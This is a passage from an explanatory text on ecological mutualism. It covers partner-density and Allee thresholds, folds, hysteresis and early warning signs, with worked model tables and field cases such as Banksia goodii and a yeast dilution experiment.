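At b = 0.3, a few individuals placed among a partner population held at 6 would multiply, but the pair cannot sustain itself. Even at the most favourable equal density, about 7, both populations shrink at a rate of 0.046. At b = 0.4 the stable equilibrium and the saddle merge, and below that value neither exists. This merger is called the fold, and it becomes important when conditions change over time. As b rises above 0.4, the threshold falls and the stable density rises, so a stronger benefit makes the pair safer. Hale and Valdovinos report that strong interactions also lower thresholds in the models they reviewed.

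García-Algarra and colleagues objected to equations of Wright's type because it was hard to find constants that produced two stable outcomes and a saddle. Their constants correspond to d = 0.1, s = 0.001, h = 15.2 and b = 0.2. For those values of d, s and h, the coexistence condition puts the minimum b at 0.193, so their example is just inside the range. The condition makes the search unnecessary. Any larger b would also have worked, so their difficulty is not evidence that the threshold exists only for a few special values.

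There is better evidence that two obligate partners need favourable conditions. Graves and colleagues used a closely related model in which they varied each population's growth rate without a partner and fixed its maximum growth rate with a partner at 2. A pair with rates of −0.1 each without a partner could coexist above a threshold, while a pair with rates of −0.5 each always died out. Two obligate partners could coexist in only a tiny area of their map of all such combinations, and they suggested that such pairs might be rare in nature. However, that area is a poor guide to how common the pairs are, because natural selection does not produce growth rates at random, and the pairs that exist today are those whose benefits were strong enough for them to survive.

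### One obligate and one facultative partner

In many lichens only one partner is obligate. In *Peltigera*, a group of leafy lichens, the fungus cannot live alone, but the cyanobacteria that supply it with nitrogen usually can. In some species more than 90 percent of the nitrogen the bacteria take from the air ends up in the fungus.

Only r₂ has to change in the model, from negative to positive. The second population then settles at a density of r₂/s when alone, while the first stays obligate, with r₁ = −0.1. Whether there is a threshold depends on how r₂/s compares with the critical partner density of 2.5.

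Suppose first that r₂ = 0.05, so that the partner reaches a density of 5 alone. An obligate population that is nearly extinct then has a growth rate of 0.067. It recovers from any density above zero, and the pair always ends up at densities of 30.5 and 42.7, so there is no bistability. Even if a disaster destroyed most of both populations, they would recover as long as a few of each survived, because the partner would return to 5 by itself and the obligate population would then grow back.

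On the graph, the partner's nullcline now starts at 5 on the vertical axis, above the obligate population's nullcline, which starts at 2.5. One curve bends downwards and the other upwards, so they cross only once, at the stable equilibrium. The obligate population still depends entirely on its partner, but it has no minimum number of its own.

If r₂ = 0.02 instead, the partner reaches a density of only 2 on its own, and a rare obligate population shrinks at a rate of 0.017. The nullclines now cross twice, at a stable equilibrium with the obligate population at 29.9 and its partner at 39.5, and at a saddle with the two at 0.11 and 2.5. When the partner starts at 2, the obligate population dies out unless it starts above about 0.18. An obligate population that starts at 1 shrinks at first, but it helps its partner grow, and it recovers when the partner's density soon passes the level it needs.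 One that starts at 0.1 dies out before its partner has grown enough.

This threshold is far lower than the 3.8 of the doubly obligate pair because recovery depends mostly on the facultative partner. It also depends on each population helping the other. If the obligate population could add at most 0.02 to its partner's growth rate instead of 0.5, the nullclines would not cross, and the obligate population would die out whatever its initial size. If it gave no help, as seems to have been the case with the house mice of St Kilda, its numbers would not affect its partner's, and its survival would depend only on whether the partner's density stayed above the critical value.

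Wang and Wu (2015), in *Stability of Mutualisms in a Lattice Gas System of Two Species*, proved similar results for a different model, in which both species live on a grid and compete for its empty sites. If the facultative species alone provides enough help, the obligate one recovers from any density. If that help falls somewhat short, the obligate species can still survive, but only if it gives strong help in return and starts at a high density. In one example, the obligate species died out from any starting density when its help to its partner was 2, in the model's units, but could persist when that help was raised to 3.5 or 6.5.

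Having one obligate partner therefore makes a threshold possible. If both partners are obligate and can coexist, there is always a threshold. Extinction is always a stable outcome for two obligate partners, because they cannot help each other enough to survive when both are very rare.

### How far the threshold depends on the equation

Wright's equation is one choice among many. The benefit could level off along a different curve, or crowding could increase differently. A threshold that disappeared under such changes would deserve little trust.

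Graves and colleagues used a different curve. They assumed that each additional partner closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between a population's current growth rate and its maximum, which makes the benefit proportional to 1 − e^(−kN), where k sets how quickly the gap closes. García-Algarra and colleagues kept the benefit proportional to the partner's density, as in 1935, but made crowding more severe as the benefit increases. They reasoned that the effect of mutualism must level off at some point, or populations would grow without limit, and they made the extra crowding proportional to the benefit to keep the model simple. They found two stable outcomes with a saddle between them, and called the boundary through the saddle the "survival watershed".

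Hale and Valdovinos describe another way to prevent unlimited growth. Benefits can stay proportional to the partner's density if each extra individual does more harm through crowding than the last.

The rows below use similar constants for all these models to show how much their results differ. Each row describes two identical obligate partners at equal densities, with a loss rate of 0.1. In the two models where the benefit levels off, it has a maximum of 0.5 and reaches half of that at a partner density of 10. In the other three, each unit of partner density adds 0.05 to the benefit.

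| Model | Threshold | Stable density |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit levels off, Wright's curve | 3.8 | 26.2 |
| Benefit levels off, exponential curve | 5.2 | 35.8 |
| Proportional benefit, crowding increases with help | 2.7 | 29.3 |
| Proportional benefit, accelerating crowding | 2.2 | 22.8 |
| Proportional benefit, ordinary crowding | 2.5 | none (unlimited growth) |

Crowding is 0.01N in the first, second and last rows. The third row starts from the same value and adds enough to cap the density at 40, and the fourth uses 0.002N². Every model has a threshold, including the unrealistic one in the last row, but the highest threshold is more than twice the lowest, even though the constants match as closely as the equations allow. The figure of 3.8 is therefore specific to one equation, and finding the threshold for a real pair would require measuring that pair's own benefits and losses.

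The agreement Hale and Valdovinos found extends to models of pollinators, seed dispersers, lichens and fungi on plant roots. It holds whether benefits level off because partners run out of time, recipients run out of flowers to pollinate, or both. Models that don't assume even mixing have also produced thresholds. In some models that track nectar separately from the plants that make it, the threshold lies between pollinators and nectar rather than between pollinators and plants. The drought in Borneo fits these models, since the wasps died out among living trees that had stopped producing figs.

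In the preprint *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions in a Mutualistic Context*, Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) offer a general reason why these models agree. They left the growth rates as unspecified functions of the two densities and studied what follows from the geometry of the nullclines. Their main assumptions are that each population's nullcline is one unbroken curve, that growth turns to decline across it, and that the two nullclines cross wherever they meet instead of just touching. If crowding also slows each population's growth at every density, then stable equilibria and saddles must alternate along the nullclines.

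For two obligate partners, this leads almost directly to a threshold. Both populations shrink when they are very rare, so extinction is stable. If the nullclines cross twice, the upper crossing must be stable and the lower one must be a saddle, lying between the stable state and extinction. This holds whatever the exact shape of the curves, which is why the equations in the table all have a threshold even though their numbers differ.

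The assumption that partners always help each other is less secure. In the model by Wang and Wu, benefits that are too strong can be fatal, because one species multiplies until it takes nearly all the space and crowds out the partner it needs. A partner can also do harm while it helps. Ants that protect a plant also feed on what it provides, and a large enough colony may do the plant more harm than good. Mian and colleagues found that two populations cannot rise and fall in lasting cycles around an equilibrium within a region where each helps the other. Such cycles can form if one partner becomes harmful at some densities. In such cases, adding more of a partner does not always make the pair safer, and the condition for coexistence derived above no longer applies.

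## Telling apart the kinds of threshold

In the previous section's model, a population fails only because it has too few partners. Living populations can fail for other reasons, but the outcome looks much the same, with numbers dropping below some level and continuing to drop. Hale and Valdovinos distinguish three causes. A partner may be too rare to sustain an abundant population, a population may be too rare to receive the help its partner offers, or a partner may be so abundant that it takes more than it gives. The causes need to be told apart because a measure that corrects one can be useless or harmful against another.

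### A partner too rare to sustain an abundant population

The two obligate partners in the previous section each settle at a density of 26.2. Suppose a disease kills almost all of the second population and leaves the first untouched. The table shows what happens to both populations when the disease leaves the second at a density of 0.3 and when it leaves it at 1.

| Time | Abundant population (0.3 left) | Rare population (0.3 left) | Abundant population (1 left) | Rare population (1 left) |
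|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 0.3 | 26.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |

With 1 left, both populations recover. With 0.3 left, both die out, although the rare population grows at first by about 26 percent per unit of time. Its many partners add 0.36 to its growth rate, and it loses only 0.1. Meanwhile, the abundant population shrinks at a rate of 0.35, because its few partners add only 0.015 to its growth rate while it loses 0.1 through its dependence and another 0.26 through crowding.

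Both populations survive only if the rare one grows large enough to support the abundant one before the abundant one becomes too scarce to support it. If the rare population starts at 0.3, it peaks near 1.3 after about 16 units of time. By then the other population has fallen to 2.9, which is just enough to offset the rare population's losses, and both then decline. If the rare population starts at 1, it reaches about 5 after 14 units, which is enough to stop the other population's fall at 7.2, and both then grow.

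The separatrix, the curve dividing pairs that will collapse from pairs that will recover, runs between these two starting points. When the first population's density is 26.2, the curve lies at a density of about 0.6 for the second, and from there it leads to the saddle, where both densities are 3.8. Early counts are a poor guide to a pair's fate because one population can still be growing in a pair that will collapse. After five time units, the abundant population has fallen by 67 percent in the pair that will collapse and 60 percent in the pair that will recover, and the rare population is growing quickly in both.

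Hale and Valdovinos conclude from this that a manager who wants to save the abundant population should add individuals to the rare one, even though the rare one seems to be recovering without help. They call this conclusion counter-intuitive. In the example, adding 0.7 to the rare population, less than 3 percent of the abundant population's density, saves both. Adding to the abundant population works far less well. If its density were doubled to 52.4, crowding would bring it back to 26.2 in about 1.5 units of time. By then the rare population would have grown from 0.3 to a little under 0.5, still short of 0.6, and both populations would die out.

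### A population too rare to receive help

In Wright's model, a lone plant among many pollinators does very well. This is wrong for many real plants, because their flowers often need pollen from another plant of the same species. If there is no other such plant nearby, a visiting bee gets food but doesn't pollinate the flower.

Hale, Maes and Valdovinos (2022), in *Simple Mechanisms of Plant Reproductive Benefits Yield Different Dynamics*, built this need into a pair of equations. If P is the density of plants and A that of the animals that visit them, the total rate of visits is the single bee's rate from the previous section multiplied by A:

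S = aAP/(1 + ahP)

Here h is the handling time, written earlier as T. For a plant that cannot fertilise itself, the share of flowers that receive pollen is at most S/(1 + S). When plants are rare, S is close to aAP, so S and each plant's chance of pollination both fall as the number of plants falls.

With the values used so far, the plants' growth rate is -0.1 without pollination, and full pollination adds 0.5. To avoid declining, the plants need pollen on at least a fifth of their flowers, which requires S to be at least 0.25. If the plant population halves, it needs twice as many pollinators to reach that figure. Adding pollinators lowers the plant density below which the population declines, but never to zero. This is an Allee threshold in the plants themselves, which the model has in addition to the partner-density threshold.

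The result is different for animals that spread seeds. In the same paper's models of them, Hale and colleagues found partner-density thresholds but no Allee effect. Because a seed does not have to reach another plant, dispersal depends on the number of visits per plant, S/P, which for rare plants is close to aA and does not shrink as they become rarer. Rarity may even help a plant, since the insects and diseases that kill seeds gather where the plants are dense.

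They also use the contrast to explain why ecologists have seldom seen a partner-density threshold in the field. An observer who saw a collapse in plants that depend on pollinators would usually attribute it to the plants' own rarity. Seed dispersal should be a better place to look. Their candidate example comes from a 2011 study by Wotton and Kelly of two New Zealand tree species, in which seed survival dropped sharply once animals ate less than 30 percent of the fruit. This is a threshold in seed survival, and it does not establish whether the tree populations would shrink below that level.

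### Banksias on road verges

The clearest field case of plants too rare to be pollinated is *Banksia goodii*, a shrub of south-western Australia. Farmers and road builders had cleared most of its habitat. Lamont and Witkowski (1992), in *Conservation requirements of roadside populations of the gazetted rare species, Banksia goodii*, examined all 15 recorded populations, nine on road verges and the rest on farms and a nature reserve.

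The plant suits such a study because its flower heads turn into woody cones that stay on it for about 15 years, and the cones that set seed carry visible fruits. Counting cones with and without fruits therefore gave a record of at least five years of success and failure, which a single bad season could not distort.

| Average per population | Road verges | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 7.8 | 163.3 |
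| Cones per plant | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Share of plants with any fertile cone | 15% | 54% |
| Share of cones that were fertile | 7% | 23% |
| Seeds per plant | 3.6 | 29.2 |

Plants on the verges flowered as much as the others but produced an eighth as many seeds. Across all the populations, the number of seeds rose linearly, by 4.3 for each cone above a threshold of about 70 cones, or seven plants. Below that threshold, Lamont and Witkowski found no seeds, and predicted that the small verge populations would eventually die out. The plants live long and usually survive fire, so the decline would be hard to see, as it would be in a fig tree without its wasps.

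Poor soil does not explain the difference. Lamont and Witkowski compared 18 features of the sites, including nutrients, texture, depth and shade, and found no significant difference in any of them. They concluded that small stands no longer attract pollinators, but they could not observe this directly because the flowers lie on the ground under the leaves. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of location, since most of the small populations grew beside roads, where traffic may keep birds and mammals away whatever the size of the stand. The exact figure of seven plants is also somewhat uncertain. When they measured populations by the area the plants covered, a curve fitted better than a straight line, and seed production was negligible up to about 20 plants.

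The journal version of *Population fragmentation may reduce fertility to zero in Banksia goodii* (Lamont, Klinkhamer and Witkowski, 1993) is subtitled "a demonstration of the Allee effect". The label fits the smallest stands, which produce no young to replace the plants that die. For the larger stands, we cannot tell from the seed counts whether 29 seeds per plant are enough to replace the adults, because seedlings are rare and appear only after fires.

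An experiment can separate the effects of patch size and site, because the experimenter decides where the plants grow. In *Allee effects limit population viability of an annual plant*, Groom (1998) reported experimental data from *Clarkia concinna*, an annual wildflower. Small patches failed to reproduce for lack of effective pollination once they passed critical thresholds. Long-lived adults can make such a failure hard to see, but an annual has none, so a patch that sets no seed is gone the next year unless older seeds survive in the soil.

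Not all banksias show the pattern seen in *Banksia goodii*. *How widespread are recruitment bottlenecks in fragmented populations* surveyed 15 populations of *Banksia marginata*, a tree of south-eastern Australia, and found no general failure to set seed. Most populations were producing young trees, though the smaller ones produced fewer. A 2019 study of the rare *Banksia nivea* by Thavornkanlapachai and colleagues, listed in CSIRO Publishing's *Articles citing this paper*, found that small population size and fragmentation did not harm its reproduction. That species grows in a naturally fragmented community, so it may have had a long time to adapt to small stands, whereas clearing fragmented the populations of *Banksia goodii*.

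The remedy here is again to add to the rare population, but this time to help that population itself. Lamont and Witkowski thought planting more *Banksia goodii* would not be enough, because pollinators respond to all the nectar in a patch of vegetation. They advised planting other nectar-rich species as well, especially ones that flower at other times. The population with by far the largest share of fertile plants shared its site with *Banksia gardneri*, which finishes flowering just as *Banksia goodii* begins.

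### A partner that takes more than it gives

Partners often feed on each other. A fungus draws sugar from the roots it supplies, and fruit-eating animals may destroy some of the seeds they carry. In 2010 the ecologists J. Nathaniel Holland and Donald DeAngelis published a model that counts these losses separately from the benefits. The benefit levels off as the partner becomes common, as in Wright's model. The loss to each individual keeps rising as the partner multiplies or the population being eaten shrinks, because there are then more partners feeding on each individual.

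A cost of that form can be added to the running example. Let the first population lose an extra 0.05N₂/(2 + N₁) from its growth rate, with everything else as before. Its growth rate is then:

| Partner density | Population at density 5 | Population at density 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.040 | −0.037 |
| 40 | −0.036 | −0.220 |

At a density of 5, the population grows if its partner's density is between about 6 and 32, and shrinks outside that range. At a density of 2, the range narrows to between about 7 and 13. Overfeeding therefore causes an Allee effect, in which a partner density of 20 lets the population grow from a density of 5 but drives it toward extinction from a density of 2.

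Hale and Valdovinos describe how a collapse of this sort unfolds. If the partner starts somewhat too abundant, both populations grow at first. Once the partner is abundant enough to do more harm than good, the population it feeds on declines while the partner keeps increasing, and eventually both die out. If the partner starts even more abundant, the decline begins at once. In some versions of the model, though, the partner starves back to low numbers in time for the other population to recover, and the two rise and fall in lasting cycles.

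In this case they advise bringing the two densities closer together, which can mean removing some of the abundant partners. Adding partners would make matters worse, even though it seems the obvious way to help a struggling mutualist.

It is uncertain how often this happens in nature. It requires costs that increase with the partner's numbers and are large enough to affect the whole population. Many costs of mutualism are closer to fixed. If a plant makes the same amount of nectar no matter how many bees visit, the cost only reduces the benefit by a constant amount, and the model again has an ordinary partner-density threshold. Hale and Valdovinos ask modellers to justify explicit cost terms with evidence about populations, because most field studies measure costs in individuals.

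### Working out which cause is at work

All three causes can make a population do worse when it is rare, so counting that population alone will not distinguish them. They differ in how the rare population does when its partner is abundant.

| Cause | Rare population | Abundant population | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner too rare to sustain an abundant population | grows at first | shrinks | add to the rare population, to save the abundant one |
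| Population too rare to receive help | shrinks | shrinks too if it is obligate | add to the rare population, to save it |
| Partner takes more than it gives | shrinks, sometimes after growing | may still be growing | reduce the abundant population or add to the rare one |

If the rare population is growing, the concern is its partner. If it is shrinking, an observer can remove some of the partners from a few plots to find out why. If the partners were overfeeding on the rare population, it should do better in those plots. If it was too rare to attract enough visits, it should do no better there and probably worse. Where nobody can run that test, adding to the rare population is the safer choice, since that remedy appears in every row of the table. It still fails if the two populations benefit each other too weakly to coexist at any density.

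### Thresholds where neither partner seems obligate

Some models appear to be exceptions to the first section's rule that a threshold between survival and extinction needs at least one obligate partner.

Hale and colleagues found that plants and pollinators that can survive without each other may still have two stable states, one sparse and one dense. Pollinators find sparse plants slowly, so few flowers receive pollen and the plants stay sparse. If the plants start out dense, pollinators find them easily and both populations stay dense. A pair that falls below the separatrix, the boundary between these two outcomes, becomes scarce but does not die out. The effect appeared only in a small range of conditions, where the habitat was harsh enough to support few plants and the pollinators were moderately good at finding them. Hale and colleagues knew of no direct evidence for the effect in nature.

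*Tipping points emerge from weak mutualism in metacommunities* (Denk and Hallatschek, 2024) models 500 patches of habitat, each able to hold about ten individuals of a species on its own. Every species is facultative, so the equations for a single patch have no threshold when chance events are left out. But a population of ten can die out by chance, and migrants from other patches then have to recolonise the empty patch. Below a certain rate of migration, a species without partners loses patches faster than it recolonises them and disappears everywhere.

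With many weakly helpful species, the whole network could survive at migration rates below that limit if it started out well populated. If the average population was too small, different species seldom met on the same patch, so they rarely helped each other and all died out. The network as a whole therefore had a strong Allee effect that no single patch had. The range of migration rates at which the starting population decided between survival and extinction widened as the number of species grew, so the result applies more to communities of many species than to pairs.

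The rule still holds in this case when the removal test is applied to the whole network. At those migration rates, a species without its partners dies out, so it is obligate there. As with the house mice of St Kilda, whether a population is dependent varies with its conditions. Chance does not always create thresholds. Denk and Hallatschek also modelled a single species with an Allee threshold in every patch, and found that chance and migration together turned its abrupt collapse into a gradual one.

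### A partner that removes a threshold

Mutualism can also remove an existing threshold. In *Global stability of the coexistence equilibrium*, Maxin, Georgescu and colleagues (2017) considered a species with a strong Allee effect and a partner that can live alone. They proved that the partner prevents the species' extinction if the species grows even when almost none of it is left, given a partner at the density it reaches by itself.

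The single population from the first section had an Allee threshold of 20 and a growth rate of −0.1 near zero density. Suppose a partner now helps it according to Wright's curve. A partner held at a density of 2 adds 0.083 to the growth rate, which lowers the threshold from 20 to about 2.8. A partner held at a density of 5 adds 0.167, which makes the growth rate positive at every low density and removes the threshold. The threshold disappears at a partner density of 2.5, the same critical density as before, because the partner again has to offset a loss of 0.1.

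This works only if the partner still helps individuals that have almost no others of their species nearby. Maxin and colleagues give a second model in which the partner reduces the species' losses but can never eliminate them, while births fall to zero as the species becomes rare. In that model, the threshold remains however common the partner is. Plants that need pollen from one another are in a similar position, because pollinators can't help a plant that has no neighbours to supply pollen. If both species have strong Allee effects of their own, extinction is always a stable outcome.

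### When the soil changes the kind

The kind of threshold a pair has can change. *A framework for predicting the dynamics of plant-mycorrhizal interactions*, a preprint by Dulay, Soriano and Amarasekare, models a plant and a fungus that lives on its roots. The fungus helps the plant take up nutrients and feeds on sugars the plant makes. The model tracks the nutrient itself, which most earlier models left out, and assumes that the fungus always needs the plant.

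If the fungus gives more than it takes, the plant reaches a greater mass than it would alone. The pair can then have a threshold like the one that arises when an obligate population's facultative partner is too sparse on its own to sustain it. If the fungus takes more than it gives, the threshold disappears, but the two populations may cycle, sometimes with swings so large that both die out.

Dulay and colleagues ran the model with 150,000 combinations of values, using field measurements where they existed. Among the roughly 32,000 combinations in which both partners lasted, 55 percent had neither a threshold nor cycles, 29 percent had a threshold and 16 percent had cycles. These shares do not estimate how common thresholds are in real soils, because nobody had measured two of the quantities the team varied, and each simulated plant had to survive alone for 20 years before the fungus arrived.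 That requirement excluded pairs in which both partners are obligate, which always have a threshold in this model.

The nutrient result is more useful because it compares each pair with itself. When Dulay and colleagues cut the nutrient supply by 20 percent, 39 percent of the lasting pairs without a threshold gained one, since a plant in poorer soil depends more on its fungus. Of the pairs that already had a threshold, 75 percent could no longer coexist at any density. When they raised the supply by 20 percent, 73 percent of the pairs with a threshold lost it, and 7 percent of the stable pairs began to cycle.

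## Following a partner's decline to collapse

The examples so far held conditions fixed and changed only the starting densities. In many real declines, conditions gradually worsen for one partner, for example because of a pesticide or a disease, while the other partner's own circumstances stay the same.

Take the pair of obligate partners that settle at a density of 26.2 each, and suppose that only the second population's death rate, d₂, rises from its starting value of 0.10. It rises slowly enough for both populations to settle at each new value of d₂.

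### Finding the fold

The first population's nullcline does not change. With the standing values it is

N₁ = (40N₂ − 100)/(10 + N₂)

The second population's nullcline now contains the changing death rate:

N₂ = 50N₁/(10 + N₁) − 100d₂

Putting the first equation into the second reduces the fraction N₁/(10 + N₁) to 0.8 − 2/N₂, which leaves N₂ = 40 − 100/N₂ − 100d₂. Multiplying by N₂ and collecting terms gives

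N₂² − (40 − 100d₂)N₂ + 100 = 0

The larger solution is the second population's stable density, and the smaller one is its density at the saddle. The two solutions multiply to 100 and add up to 40 − 100d₂. As d₂ rises, their sum falls while their product stays the same, so they move closer together. They meet at 10, when their sum is 20 and d₂ is 0.20. This is the fold. Above this value of d₂, the equation has no real solution and both populations die out.

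| Death rate of second population | Stable densities (first, second) | Saddle (first, second) | Loss that would doom the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26.2, 26.2 | 3.8, 3.8 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 23.3, 20 | 6.7, 5 | 73% |
| 0.19 | 18.9, 13.7 | 11.1, 7.3 | 44% |
| 0.20 | 15, 10 | 15, 10 | any |
| above 0.20 | none | none | none needed |

The last column gives the approximate share of both populations that a single disaster would have to kill to push the pair across the separatrix.

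At the fold, the two populations still have densities of 15 and 10. A slight further rise in d₂ drives both to extinction, even though the first population's death rate has not changed. The second population also declines faster as d₂ nears the fold. Raising d₂ from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers its density by 1.2, while raising d₂ from 0.19 to 0.20 lowers it by 3.7.

The jump occurs because a loss in one population causes further losses through the other. Suppose the second population's density falls by 1. At d₂ = 0.10, the first population gets less help and settles 0.38 lower, which lowers the second by another 0.15. Each further loss in the second population is 15 percent of the one before, so the losses soon become negligible. That share rises to 25 percent at d₂ = 0.15 and 53 percent at 0.19. At the fold it reaches 100 percent, so each loss causes another of the same size and the decline continues.

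### Dependence in one direction

If something outside the pair sets the partner's density, as with the people of St Kilda and their house mice, you can read the first population's density directly from its nullcline.

| Partner density | Dependent population settles at |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 |

The dependent population shrinks smoothly to zero as its partner declines to the critical density of 2.5, because a loss in the dependent population never causes further losses through the partner. Mathematicians call this kind of threshold a transcritical bifurcation.

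The top row has the same densities as the fold, 15 and 10, but here they are safe. If a disaster kills half of the dependent population, the partner stays at 10 and the dependent population grows back. In the two-way pair at the fold, the partner would also lose much of the help it receives, and both would die out.

A population with a smooth threshold can still go extinct quickly if its partner disappears quickly, as on St Kilda. But if the population has no Allee effect of its own, a small change in the partner can cause a large collapse only if the two populations benefit each other.

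Two-way benefits do not guarantee an abrupt collapse. In the model by Graves and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the mutual benefits outweigh crowding when both populations are sparse. If crowding is stronger, an obligate population with a facultative partner declines smoothly to zero as its growth rate falls. If the benefits are stronger, coexistence can end abruptly at a fold. A facultative partner then survives alone, but if both partners are obligate, both die out.

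### Slow decline past the fold

A pair that has just passed the fold can look stable for a long time. Suppose the two populations have settled at d₂ = 0.19 and d₂ then rises to 0.21, where they cannot coexist.

| Time | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 40 | 15 | 10 |
| 60 | 14 | 9 |
| 80 | 12 | 7 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 120 | 5 | 2 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.2 |

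Between times 40 and 60 the second population shrinks by about 12 percent, or 0.6 percent per unit of time. Ordinary counting errors could hide a decline that slow. The decline is slow because growth and loss still almost balance near the densities where the stable state used to be. This slow phase lasts longer the closer the death rate is to the fold. A rate of 0.2025, a quarter as far past the fold, would make it last roughly twice as long.

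A smooth threshold also produces a slow decline. If the partner in the one-way case stays at exactly 2.5, the dependent population takes 93 units of time to fall from 15 to 1, compared with 19 if it has no partner. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) describes the same behaviour in a single population whose births only just match its deaths when it is rare.

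The delay leaves time to act, but a longer wait requires a larger intervention. In the example, returning the death rate from 0.21 to 0.19 saves both populations if it happens by time 80, but not if it happens at time 85. Returning the rate to 0.10 still saves them at time 115, but not at time 120.

### Restoring conditions after a collapse

At time 120 the densities are about 4.9 and 2.4. With d₂ back at 0.10, a pair at 26.2 would stay there indefinitely, but this pair is on the extinction side of the separatrix and continues to extinction. This dependence on past as well as present conditions is called hysteresis.

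How much better conditions must become before a collapsed population recovers depends on the model. Bose, Pal and Karmakar (2017), in *Allee dynamics*, analysed a single species in which each individual's risk of death is highest when the species is rare. For the version with the Allee effect only in mortality, they derived the range of the mortality constant β over which survival and extinction are both stable:

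ρ < β < ρ(K + σ)²/(4σK)

Here ρ is the basic birth rate, K is the carrying capacity and σ is the density at which the extra mortality has halved. With ρ = 3, K = 12 and σ = 2, the range runs from 3 to 6.125. An established population therefore collapses when β rises above 6.125, but a few survivors can rebuild it only once β falls below 3.

Two obligate partners have no such return point. Lowering d₂ to 0.05 moves the saddle to 1.9 and 3.1, which makes rescue easier, but extinction remains a stable outcome as long as neither population can live alone. A pair that has fallen too far therefore needs new individuals as well as better conditions to recover.

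Models of whole communities give similar results. *Reviving collapsed plant–pollinator networks from a single species* used the structures of 115 recorded networks and varied a parameter representing environmental conditions. The networks collapsed when the parameter fell to 1.5 or below, and 94 percent never fully recovered, even when it rose to 4.85. In *Pesticide Mediated Critical Transition in Plant-Pollinator Networks* (2023), contamination raised the pollinators' rate of decline and weakened the mutualism. After a collapse, the simulated communities recovered only at much lower contamination than the level at which they had collapsed, and some did not recover at all.

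These figures come from simulations, and newcomers from elsewhere can change the outcome, as happened when fig wasps returned to Lambir. Hysteresis is most serious when a decline covers the whole area from which newcomers might come.

Partners that can live alone may still collapse suddenly. *Facultative mutualisms* considers species that create habitat for others and that already do better in dense stands. It argues that a mutualist can help such a species withstand more stress, but can also create or widen a range of conditions with two stable outcomes. The species then holds out longer, but may collapse abruptly when the stress exceeds what the mutualist can offset. It recovers only once conditions are better than they were when it collapsed.

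### Extinction by chance before the fold

The equations are deterministic, but real populations fluctuate. As d₂ rises, the stable state and the saddle move closer together, so a smaller disturbance can push both populations into collapse. A storm that killed half of each population would be survivable at d₂ = 0.15 but fatal at 0.19. Collapse is therefore likely to happen before d₂ reaches the fold, at a time that depends on chance.

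Extinction risk depends heavily on the kind of luck involved. Individuals die or fail to breed at random even in a constant environment, but these accidents largely cancel out in a big population. In the models that Ovaskainen and Meerson reviewed, the mean time to extinction from this cause alone grows exponentially with the carrying capacity K, in proportion to e^(cK) for some constant c. If c is 0.1, raising K from 100 to 200 multiplies the mean time by about 22,000.

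Bad years are different because they affect the whole population at once. When the environment varies strongly from year to year and the years are independent, the mean time to extinction grows only as a power of the carrying capacity, K. If the power is 2, doubling K multiplies the time by four. If bad years come in long enough runs, raising K gives almost no extra protection.

Ovaskainen and Meerson report that the mean time to extinction for a population with a strong Allee effect depends mainly on how long random births and deaths take to reduce it from its carrying capacity to the Allee threshold. Below the threshold, the population tends to shrink even without bad luck. The same reasoning suggests why a narrowing gap between the stable state and the saddle is dangerous for two dependent populations, though they can cross the separatrix at many different points.

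Feng, Qiu and Wang (2024), in *Tipping Points in Seed Dispersal Mutualism Driven by Environmental Stochasticity*, let the death rates of plants and animals vary at random in Hale and colleagues' seed-dispersal model. Stronger variation typically made a shift from coexistence to extinction more likely and made it happen sooner. The added variation changed the risk most for pairs that started near the separatrix, but strong enough variation, especially in the plants, also endangered pairs far from it.

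Chance could also rescue a pair that would otherwise have died out, by moving it across the separatrix. Feng and colleagues found that rescue was usually most likely at intermediate levels of variation. Random changes in animal numbers made it more likely, while random changes in plant numbers slowed it down. A manager who knows only the average densities and the position of the separatrix can therefore judge only how likely collapse is, and can't treat any distance from the separatrix as safe.

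### Why recovery slows down

Near the fold, a loss in one population reduces its partner, which causes a further loss in the first population more than half as large as the original. The pair therefore takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This effect, called critical slowing down, is the basis of most proposed warning signs. The table gives the time a small disturbance takes to shrink by half, first in the two-way pair and then in the population whose partner's density is set from outside.

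| Two-way pair: death rate | Time to halve | One-way dependence: partner density | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.3 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.15 | 6.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.19 | 16 | 3 | 45 |

Recovery times are hard to measure in the field, but slow recovery also shows up in ordinary population counts. The effects of one random disturbance persist when the next arrives, so they add up and the counts vary more. Each count also resembles the previous one more closely, which is measured as higher autocorrelation. If disturbances of the same size keep hitting the pair, the variance of its slowest fluctuations is about 1.5 times its original value at d₂ = 0.15 and 3.8 times at 0.19. The correlation between counts one unit of time apart rises from 0.85 to 0.90 and then 0.96 at the same two values.

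The right-hand side of the table shows that recovery slows just as clearly before a smooth decline to zero as before a jump. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) makes the same point about the research as a whole: rising variance and autocorrelation can precede changes that are not catastrophic, so they do not show which kind of change is coming.

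### The yeast experiment

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) ran the best-known laboratory test, reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. They grew budding yeast on sucrose, which the cells break down outside their walls. Much of the resulting sugar drifts to other cells, so yeast cells grow better with others nearby. Growth per cell was about 40 percent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones.

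Each day the team moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which acts like a death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, one part in 750 went forward, so a culture had to double about nine and a half times a day to keep its density. Dai and colleagues used eight dilution factors and started cultures at many different densities, so they could locate the stable density and the threshold by experiment instead of inferring them from a model.

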